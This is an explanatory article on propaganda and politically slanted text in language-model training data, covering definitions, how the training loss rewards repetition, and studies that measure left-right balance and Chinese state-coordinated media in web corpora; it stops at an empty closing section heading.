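# Propaganda and Politically Biased Text in the Training Data of Language Models

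## What propaganda is and how a language model learns from text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. Developers take much of that material from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The web holds campaign speeches, partisan news sites, the output of state broadcasters and many social media posts, and people wrote much of this to win support for a party, a government or a cause. Researchers in computer science and political science now study whether a model learns the views in such text and reproduces them in its answers to users.

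To study propaganda in training data, researchers need a definition of propaganda that they can apply to an actual document, and an explanation of how a model learns from a sentence that appears nine hundred times.

### Propaganda, slant and falsehood

The word "propaganda" goes back to 1622, when the Vatican set up the Sacra Congregatio de Propaganda Fide to spread the Catholic faith. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, trace the word's bad reputation to that body's campaign against Protestantism. They define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to further the propagandist's aims. This definition depends on the sender's purpose, so a message can be accurate, openly signed and in a good cause and still be propaganda. They count John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as propaganda,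 although Ford had filmed the real battle and nobody hid who made it.

Jacques Ellul, a French theorist writing in the 1960s, defined propaganda much more broadly. He held that nearly all biased messages in a society are propaganda, even when the bias is unconscious. Jowett and O'Donnell reject this definition because analysing propaganda requires being able to distinguish it from everything else.

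The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross proposed a narrower definition in 2002, in which propaganda is "an epistemically defective message" used to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. A message is defective if it is false, inappropriate, or connected to the audience's other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way. In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques defend this account with some refinements. They object that definitions based on purpose alone are too broad. For example, a well-known 1938 definition by the American Institute for Propaganda Analysis covers any expression designed to influence others towards a predetermined end, which includes a scientist's attempt to convince her colleagues.

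Scholars disagree about whether propaganda needs an intention (Ellul thought not) and whether it needs a flaw (Jowett and O'Donnell do not require one). They agree much more widely that it need not be false. Bonard and colleagues borrow the example of a national news service in wartime that reports a battle with light losses and omits another with heavy losses. Each sentence is true, but the audience assumes it has heard what matters and comes away with a false picture of the war. Stanley (2015), in *How Propaganda Works*, imagines a non-Muslim American politician who announces, "There are Muslims among us," a true statement used to spread fear.

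Stanley also denies that propagandists must be insincere. Hitler believed his claims about Jews and also used them to win support. Stanley considers such sincerity typical, since people who hold a flawed ideology tend to express it in good faith. Bonard and colleagues accept that true statements can be propaganda, but they reject Stanley's view that propaganda is not bad by definition. They think this view makes propaganda hard to distinguish from journalism, public education or fair persuasion.

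Someone sorting millions of web pages cannot settle that dispute for each page, so a workable definition for training data has to be broad. Propaganda here means text that someone made or coordinated to shape opinion for a political purpose, whether it is true, false or selective. Its accuracy has to be checked separately.

Several related terms overlap with propaganda. The definitions of misinformation and disinformation below follow Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. The Council of Europe's *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment* summarises their report.

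| Term | Must it be false? | Intention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | No | To shape opinion for a political purpose | The news service that reports only the battle with light losses |
| Political slant (a consistent lean towards one political side) | No | None needed | A reporter who, without noticing, quotes farmers far more often than inspectors in every story on water rules |
| Misinformation | Yes | No harm meant | A neighbour who passes on the wrong polling date |
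| Disinformation | Yes | Harm meant, and the sharer knows it is false | A campaign that sends out the wrong polling date to keep opponents at home |

Wardle and Derakhshan add malinformation, which is genuine information that someone shares to do harm, often by making private information public. A stance is narrower than a slant because it is support for or opposition to one policy, person or institution. A text can oppose a dam, for example, without leaning left or right on anything else.

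Legal and commercial rules use yet other definitions. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), found that the dominant EU definitions have four parts: the content is verifiably false or misleading, it could harm society, someone spreads it intentionally, and the aim is economic or political gain. The large online platforms mostly do not follow all four, partly because they are unwilling to judge intent. Intent is also hard to judge when filtering a training corpus, because a web page rarely contains evidence of its author's motives. A filter for falsehood would also fail to remove the battle report.

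### Why some researchers avoid the word

People use "propaganda" to discredit the other side. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) described how people reserve the word for promotion with "bad" ends and call the same effort something else when the ends are good. By that rule, the pamphlet pointed out, American historians could not apply the word to Sam Adams's writings for the American Revolution. When Ford's editor asked whether the Midway film would be propaganda, Ford told him never to use that word again in his presence. Stanley accepts that charges of propaganda will always be political, because it is often unclear at the time whether a contribution to public debate is propaganda. Wardle and Derakhshan likewise refuse to use "fake news" because politicians apply it to coverage they dislike.

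For this reason, Waight, Yang and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" instead in their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models* (2026). The term means news that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet prints it. It is useful because researchers can test for it by comparing an article with a known government script, without judging whether the article is true or sincere. It leaves out text from parties, companies and campaign groups, which may be just as purposeful.

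State-coordinated media also differs from state media, which is defined by who owns, runs or heavily influences the outlet. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media range from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. A government script in a privately owned newspaper is state-coordinated, though the newspaper is not a state outlet. A BBC report produced without government involvement comes from state media but is not state-coordinated.

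### The training stages

Developers begin with a model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, they feed it large amounts of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical use. In post-training, developers train the model on further data that brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions.

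*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in unusual detail for six models, whose training data and code the team also released. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. Software pipelines had generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data, so people did not write all the text in a modern corpus. A middle stage continued the same kind of prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. For post-training, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results and training makes successful attempts more likely. The team finished by training the model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

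Post-training data are usually far smaller than pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion of post-training data, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. Political news on the open web therefore enters mainly through pretraining, where the data are so large that a person could read only a tiny fraction of them. Even a small amount of post-training data can matter a good deal, though, because it comes last and directly affects how the model answers.

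With live web search, the chatbot fetches pages while it is answering, and the model reads them together with the user's question without changing its parameters. Propaganda on these pages can influence the answer even if the training corpus contained none. Repetition matters here too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models' preferences among sources could flip when less credible sources simply repeated their information.

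### What the training objective measures

Pretraining lowers a single number, the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t in a document, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident correct prediction has p near 1 and adds almost nothing to the loss, but the loss rises steeply as p approaches 0. The sum runs over every position in every document.

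Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages that begin "The protest was". In 900 of them the next words are "a foreign plot", and in the other 100 they are "about bread prices". Treat each continuation as a single unit. (With several tokens the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, which leaves the result unchanged.) If the model gives "a foreign plot" the probability q, and the bread prices the remaining 1 − q, these passages contribute

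−900 log q − 100 log(1 − q)

to the loss. The minimum lies where 900/q = 100/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. The average loss per passage is then about 0.33, using natural logarithms. An even-handed q of 0.5 would raise it to 0.69, and a near-certain 0.99 would raise it to 0.47. A model that put only 0.1 on the foreign plot would pay 2.08. Now suppose that the protest really was about bread prices. None of these numbers changes, since the formula has no term for truth. It rewards a match with the corpus.

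Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran an experiment close to this toy case. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from an even split to differences in the length of the answers. When the errors were random, the correct answer's share rose to 59.0% in the largest model. When solutions following the consistent false rule made up 60% of the total, the models ranked them above the correct ones in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

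These results support the arithmetic above, but they have limits. One consistent false rule of a different design did fare worse than the truth, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. His models are much smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims. Political text is also messier than algebra, since a real corpus would contain other documents about the price of bread that year, and a capable model may connect them with the protest.

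The model predicts each token from x_<t, all the text before it, including any sign of who is speaking. If all 900 "foreign plot" passages appeared under a ministry's letterhead, a model could learn to predict the phrase after that letterhead and bread prices elsewhere. Once other sites reprint the passages without the letterhead, the model loses that cue. Waight and colleagues describe this as a kind of laundering that makes a government's words look like objective text.

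### Repetition, wording and language

Each time a passage recurs, training pushes the model's parameters in the same direction, whereas accounts of an event written in different people's own words push towards partly different continuations. This makes scripted news, which many outlets print almost word for word, very easy to learn. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition and memorisation the most widely corroborated result in the earlier research it reviews. Larger models memorise more, and after fewer repetitions. Removing duplicates from the corpus reduces memorisation.

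A model can learn to recite a fact without being able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to existing models from the Qwen3 family, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They taught some facts by repeating one statement in two fixed formats and others through 24 varied examples. They then graded the answers leniently, by whether the fact appeared, and strictly, by whether the answer responded correctly to the question. After repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict one, so the models could often state the fact but not apply it. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

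For propaganda, this suggests that a slogan repeated in one fixed wording may teach a model little more than how to complete the slogan, while a message rephrased by many writers could affect the model's answers to questions nobody anticipated. This is an inference, since O'Neill and colleagues studied single facts and brief additional training, and did not test political text or pretraining.

The language of the question affects the answer because the user's words are part of x_<t. Suppose the 1,000 protest passages are all in Russian, and that among 1,000 English passages only 100 mention a foreign plot. The model minimizes its loss by giving the plot a probability of 0.9 after the Russian opening and 0.1 after the English one. Real models carry some knowledge across languages, so the two probabilities are never separated this cleanly. The separation tends to be sharper between languages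 that share little vocabulary, such as Chinese and English.

The mix of available text also varies widely by language. In a large multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The share is lower in Chinese because there is much more text from other sources.

A model's answers can differ between two languages for reasons other than propaganda. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models' judgments of political figures vary with both the language of the prompt and the region the model comes from, and that the two effects are hard to separate. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may make up much of its training data. But a developer's region also affects its choice of training data and its moderation rules. Ordinary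 Russian or Chinese writers may also see their country more warmly than foreigners do, without any official pressure.

### From a web page to public debate

The worry about propaganda in training data depends on a chain of seven links, any of which can fail. Most studies test only one or two. For example, counting the state media pages in a corpus tests crawling and filtering, but not whether any model learned from those pages.

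1. Someone writes the text. Governments publish theirs free of charge and in bulk, and they need not have language models in mind for the rest of the chain to follow. A campaign that runs on television or in closed chat groups, on the other hand, may leave little text on the open web.

2. A crawler copies it. Publishers can block crawlers, and many now do. The effect is lopsided, according to Li and colleagues. From late 2024 the number of English-language pages from editorially independent state outlets fell several-fold in the crawls they studied, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

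3. Filters keep it. Developers discard pages that look poor in quality and try to remove duplicates. How they do so affects how much repetition survives. The corpora that Li and colleagues searched had duplicates taken out within each crawl or collection, but not across the whole. Of the 118 million state media articles they found, 58 million would remain after a full clean-up.

4. The model learns it. Other writing on the same subject may outweigh it, or the model may memorise the phrasing without adopting the view.

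5. What the model learned survives post-training. Later training can bury earlier lessons. After O'Neill and colleagues had taught a model twenty facts in a row by repeated statement, it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly. Yet where a model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the boost in likelihood that training had given it. A model that no longer voices a claim may therefore still hold a trace of it.

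6. It reaches users. Somebody has to ask a question that draws the material out, perhaps in one particular language. Live web search may put quite different pages in front of the model at that moment.

7. It affects debate. Experiments have found that chatbots can persuade people, but a shift in one reader's opinion is a long way from a shift in an election or a public argument.

Text can also influence a model's answers through live web search, without being used in pretraining or post-training. It only has to appear in the search results and be used in the answer. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about disputed territories. When the system retrieved a country's state media, the model's answers moved towards that country's claims. They moved furthest when the articles were in English, and so aimed at foreign readers.

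## Finding and counting political text in a training corpus

To count the political text in a corpus, researchers have mostly labelled documents by their publisher, by the persuasive techniques in their wording, or by whether they can be traced to something a government wrote. These methods give very different totals, and none finds everything that a broad definition of propaganda includes.

### Labelling by outlet, wording or origin

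Labelling pages by outlet is the method that takes the least work. Researchers start with a list of sites that someone has already rated, such as the one kept by the independent organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, and give every page the label of its site. The early audits of C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl, also looked at where text came from. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found unexpectedly large amounts of text from patents and US military websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis of the sites in C4 identified content tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories. A list of sites cannot show how much of each site's text is political or whether a model learned anything from it.

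Outlet labels also misclassify some articles. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, point out that propagandistic outlets publish ordinary news to build credibility, and that respected outlets sometimes run articles that push an agenda. They consider outlet labels good enough for training a detector but not for testing one.

They instead had six professional annotators go through 451 news articles and mark every passage that used one of 18 techniques, such as loaded language, name calling, appeals to fear and flag-waving. The annotators disagreed a great deal despite working from written definitions. The team measured agreement with γ (gamma), which compares both where two people marked a passage and how they labelled it. A γ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two pairs of annotators, working independently,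 reached 0.30 and 0.34 on the passages alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. The team considered these values low, even though γ is a strict measure.

The annotators disagreed mostly because one had missed a passage, rather than because they had labeled it differently. When the pairs met with a third person to settle the differences, they kept 53% of the passages that only one annotator had marked.

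Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, turned this material into a public competition for detection software, with 536 articles, 8,981 marked passages and a list of techniques cut to 14. Their reported average γ of 0.6 compares each annotator with the final labels, which the same annotators had helped to decide. The earlier values of about 0.3 are a better guide to how closely two people working independently would agree.

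People agree more easily about whole articles. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), agreement was high when annotators only had to say whether each of 200 articles was propaganda. The same paper dropped one technique, "doubt", because people agreed too little about it. Its detector caught 68% of the propaganda passages in the 2019 material. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.63 on marked passages for a set of 1,266 Indian news articles. That score is based on 20 articles with 46 marked passages, and its formula, unlike the one for γ, does not subtract chance agreement, so the two cannot be compared directly.

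Annotators' own politics are another problem, especially when comparing left with right. In early trials with ordinary online workers, Da San Martino and colleagues found that people were unlikely to recognise even blatant propaganda when they agreed with it, so they hired professionals instead.

Technique labels miss propaganda that works by leaving facts out. Both versions of the list omit "card stacking", presenting only the facts that favour one side, because an annotator would need other sources to notice what was missing. The labels would therefore miss the wartime news service that reports only the battle with light losses. They also apply to plenty of ordinary journalism. Loaded language is by far the most common technique in the data, and one of the 2020 examples is the headline "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests injecting disinfectant to kill virus". A newspaper could print that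 just to attract readers.

Researchers can trace a document to a government script instead of judging its tone. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), by four of the people who later wrote the *Nature* paper on state media, introduced a way to do this for Chinese newspapers. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, describes the procedure. The researchers looked for groups of near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers, because ordinary shared content, such as weather reports and football results, rarely spreads that widely. They then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked instructions from the propaganda authorities.

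The method found scripts that neither an outlet list nor a technique detector would catch. Commercial newspapers printed them, as did Communist Party papers. Scripted articles made up 9.8% of articles on law and crime and 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. One scripted article from May 2012 covered heavy rain and the disaster response in a factual tone.

Tracing works only where a government distributes scripts and researchers can reconstruct them. It misses paraphrases of a script and may count criticism that quotes one at length.

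### Estimating the balance of left and right

Most political text in a corpus was not written from a script and may not be propaganda at all. Counting how many documents lean each way is more useful for assessing slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the broadest estimate so far in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which has since been revised to cover newer models. They chose Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap. For Olmo 3, they also examined two post-training collections, one of example answers and one of paired answers that teach the model which answer is preferred.

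The largest of these corpora is 4.05 terabytes, so the team worked from random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document in a corpus the same chance of being in the sample. A program keeps the first N documents, then goes through the rest in order. The i-th document has probability N/i of replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. N was 500,000 for Dolma 3, Olmo's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 for the others, except the small preference collection, which the team used in full. They excluded subsets devoted to code and mathematics and removed non-English text.

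Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. If one model's label was neutral and the other's was left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one label was left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label. This rule finds more slanted documents than either model alone, but it also labels more neutral documents as slanted.

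| Corpus | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
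| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with about 2.5% of the post-training documents. The share of a whole corpus is probably lower than 5.4%, because the sample excludes code and mathematics. A balanced report on an election counts as neutral, so the figure does not cover all writing about politics.

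The post-training collections contain a smaller amount of slanted text, but that text is split much more unevenly between left and right. The counts are small, though, with only 523 of the example answers leaning right.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also covered partly different topics. Both discussed the federal government, climate and relations with China. Left-leaning documents more often dealt with minority rights, affordable housing, renewable energy and gender equality, and right-leaning ones with taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and abortion law. The training data may therefore contain both sides of some questions and mostly one side of others, which a single ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents does not show.

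The instructions to the two classifying models are based on American politics. They define "left" as a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints and "right" as the Republican or conservative equivalent, and the models have to apply these categories even to documents about Indian or British politics. The instructions also give "death tax" as an example of a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so a model that followed the list too literally could mark an accountant's advice page as left-leaning.

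### Correcting the ratio for classification errors

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier in two ways, and the results can be used to adjust the ratio for the classifier's mistakes. One test used 2,923 American news articles that people with training in politics had labelled individually. For the other, the team built a set called StancePol from 200 documents in the Dolma corpus. Two people recorded whether each document supported, opposed or was neutral on eight policy issues. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (kappa), averaged 0.655, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was highest on environmental protection (0.887) and lowest on restrictive financial policy (0.483), which covers budget cuts and debt reduction. Based on these stances, the team classed 81 documents as left-leaning and 64 as right-leaning.

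Two rates describe the classifier's errors. Precision is the share of documents labelled left that really are left, and recall is the share of truly left documents that the classifier found. Multiplying a count by precision takes out the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

On StancePol, precision and recall were 0.97 and 0.81 for the left, and 0.85 and 0.89 for the right. For the Dolma 3 sample this gives

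left: 18,196 × 0.97 / 0.81 ≈ 21,790

right: 10,260 × 0.85 / 0.89 ≈ 9,800

The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rises from 1.77 to about 2.2, or to about 2.3 with the error rates from the news articles. The classifier seems to miss left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, usually by calling them neutral, so the published ratio may understate the lean to the left.

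That correction assumes the error rates from the test also hold in the corpus. There is good reason to doubt this, because the left-right version of StancePol contains no neutral documents, so its precision figures count only the cases in which the classifier confused left with right. In the Dolma 3 sample, the classifier labeled about 445,000 of the 474,000 documents (94%) as neutral. With so many neutral documents, mislabeling even a tiny share of them as left or right changes the result.

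If the classifier wrongly marks 1% of neutral documents as left and another 1% as right, each side's count includes about 4,450 documents that do not belong there. Removing them and applying the same recall as before gives a ratio of about 2.6. If the classifier instead wrongly marks 2% of neutral documents as left and none as right, the ratio falls to about 1.0 and the lean disappears.

The tests do not show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The classifier marked 14% of the neutral news articles as slanted. The rate for neutral documents in Dolma 3 must be much lower, since the classifier marked only 6% of all documents there as slanted, correctly or not. This is plausible because most neutral web pages are about topics like cooking or software rather than Congress. The best check would be to sample a few hundred documents that the classifier marked left or right, have people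 of differing politics read them, and calculate precision from their judgments. The published 95% interval for the ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, does not help here because it covers only sampling error.

As a rough check, the team sorted 94 widely read American news outlets by whether more of their articles leaned left or right, then looked for these outlets among the slanted documents. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matches in Dolma 3 and 85.9% in RefinedWeb. This agrees with the classifier on the direction of the lean, but it is weaker support than it appears because 74 of the 94 outlets lean left. If every outlet contributed equally, 79% of the matches would come from left-leaning outlets.

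These English-language corpora probably lean left, because the lean appears in all six collections and in both kinds of count. The exact ratio is much less certain than two decimal places suggest.

### Comparing the data with the model

Ceron and colleagues also asked whether models hold the same positions as their training data. For this they measured stance on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, the environment, and law and order. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each document supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the corpus's stance is

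(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives +0.59. For restrictive migration policy, 234 documents were in favour and 280 against, which gives −0.09.

The team measured the models' own stances by asking them about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in many wordings. They then compared each model's eight scores with the eight scores for its data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of model and data. For Olmo 3 it ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 depending on the training stage, and it was above 0.9 even before post-training. For Pythia it was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because that model often failed to give a usable answer.

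This striking result does not prove that the documents caused the models' stances, and the team does not claim that it does. Each correlation is based on only eight points. The stances in the four pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match the Pile almost as well as they match RefinedWeb, although Falcon never trained on the Pile. The result fits the idea that models pick up the general outlook of English web text, but it cannot link a particular model to a particular corpus. A language model also judged the documents, so any slant that language models share could have made the two sets of scores more similar. Separating these explanations requires changing the data and training a model again.

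### Tracing Chinese state text

Waight and colleagues counted a narrower category of text in their *Nature* paper, so their count is easier to defend. Their first study looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl. They compared the 189.5 million documents in its Chinese part with two reference collections: scripted newspaper articles found by the method described above, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app.

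The project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. Software split each document into words and listed every run of five consecutive words. It then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for two documents, which is 0 if they share no five-word run and 1 if the lists are identical. If no run occurs twice within a document, the formula is simply

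similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any reference article. Two articles with 300 runs each would need to share 60. A web page that reprints a whole 300-run article would match if the page were up to 25 times as long as the article, but a 300-run page that quotes 50 runs from that article would score 0.17 and fall short. Most paraphrases would not match. The threshold is fairly demanding as a measure of copied text, and the total is a low estimate of how far the government's message spread.

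About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was much higher among documents most relevant to political questions, reaching 24% among those that mentioned the Party's plenums, the periodic meetings of its Central Committee.

In the headline comparison, the matched share is about 41 times the share of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia's domain. This compares state text only with the Wikipedia pages in these web crawls. Developers often add Wikipedia to their training data as a separate collection, as the makers of several of the open models that Ceron and colleagues compared did, so the ratio in a finished training mix could be much lower.

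Only about 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news domains, and the rest came from other websites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer who blocked all the known domains would leave almost nine-tenths of the matched documents in place. This also helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted by outlet, attributed only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state media. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, the *Nature* paper's corresponding author, describes the spread of this text as recirculation through "newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages".

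### Testing what a model has memorised

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so outside researchers cannot search it, but a memorisation test can give indirect evidence of what it contains. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a distinctive text and checks whether it continues in the original words. If it does, and the continuation is too specific to guess, the text was probably in the training data, most likely several times.

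The second study by Waight and colleagues tested models on 2,000 phrases, each 20 units long. Half were typical of state-coordinated media and half came from general Chinese web text. A statistical method called LASSO had selected the phrases that best distinguished the two kinds of text. The team gave each model the first half of a phrase and measured the edit distance between its continuation and the real second half. This is the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, which the team then divided by the length. Anything below 0.4 counted as memorised, so an ending of 20 characters could contain up to seven errors.

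The five models were GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. They completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. This comparison is the most valuable part of the design because a model fluent in Chinese might guess some endings without having seen the phrases. The test cannot show which website a phrase came from, and official slogans may be easier to guess than ordinary prose because they follow set formulas.

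The project has since repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. *Memorization Evidence*, the project's page on this work, reports higher rates for newer and larger models, and the rates are still higher for state phrases than for general web text. The finding therefore extends beyond models from 2023 and 2024.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the team had to change the procedure. They explicitly instructed the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also changed the scoring to count the best match anywhere in the continuation rather than only at the start. They applied the new scoring to both old and new models, but a longer continuation has more places for a match. Comparing state phrases with general web phrases within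 a single model avoids this problem, since both went through the same procedure.

### Archived text that the model could not recite

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates influence operations for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, has tried to trace particular propaganda campaigns from the web into a model. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, the lab searched Common Crawl for each campaign's pages, then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of known articles. It chose a base model because post-training makes chatbots less likely to continue a text word for word.

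The results differed sharply from one campaign to the next:

- Common Crawl had archived an RT article from January 2023 at least 17 times that year. It repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 archived pages from one of its sites. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that content.
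- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had many indexed pages, but the ones the researchers checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.
- A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, which did not depend on JavaScript, came back almost verbatim.
- The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, went from 37 archived English-language pages in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Llama's training data end in December 2023, too early to contain most of them, so the researchers could not test whether a model had learned from them.

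The Doppelgänger result shows why counting pages in an archive is a poor way to measure their influence on a model. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a text reaches a model. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The model's failure to reproduce the pages is consistent with both explanations, and it does not show whether they had some weaker effect on the model's answers.

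DFRLab writes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, but its audit does not test this. Each release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release. The pages could still have a noticeable effect on a narrow topic about which little else exists, but that would need separate evidence. The recitation tests also used hand-picked articles and had no comparison group of ordinary news, so they show that Llama memorised some state propaganda but not whether it did so more readily than other text.

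### Whether crawlers see more propaganda than news

The mix of text in a corpus also depends on which websites allow crawlers. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, although earlier research suggests that the major AI crawlers generally comply. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

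For pretraining, the most relevant crawler is CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. In September 2023, 4.79% of the reputable sites and 0.97% of the misinformation sites excluded it. By May 2025, the figures were 48.31% and 3.14%. If every site had the same number of pages and CCBot obeyed every exclusion request, the ratio of misinformation pages to reputable pages it could collect would be about 1.9 times what it would be with no blocking.

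That is a rough upper guide, not an estimate for any real corpus, since the study did not examine training data. Common Crawl keeps its older archives, so articles it collected before a newspaper blocked it may still be available for training. The imbalance should therefore be greatest for recent events. Some sites also block crawlers at the server, regardless of their robots.txt rules, and the gap can disappear for this kind of blocking. For example, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The study did not measure paywalls, which could exclude more professional journalism. Some developers pay publishers for access to their archives, which reduces the imbalance.

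Misinformation also differs from propaganda. A site selling false cancer cures would count in this study, while an accurate but tightly controlled state outlet might not. Li and colleagues address propaganda more directly. They found that English-language crawls have lost a far larger share of pages from independent state outlets than from controlled ones. Together, the two studies make it likely that newer crawls contain relatively more text from government-controlled outlets than older ones did, at least in English. Neither shows how much of that difference remains after developers filter the data.

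Reprinting probably widens the gap between the amount of state-scripted news in a corpus and the amount from newspapers that block crawlers. Those newspapers usually also object to other sites copying their articles, while a government that scripts the news wants as many copies as possible, and a crawler can collect any of them.

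## Testing whether political text changes a model's views

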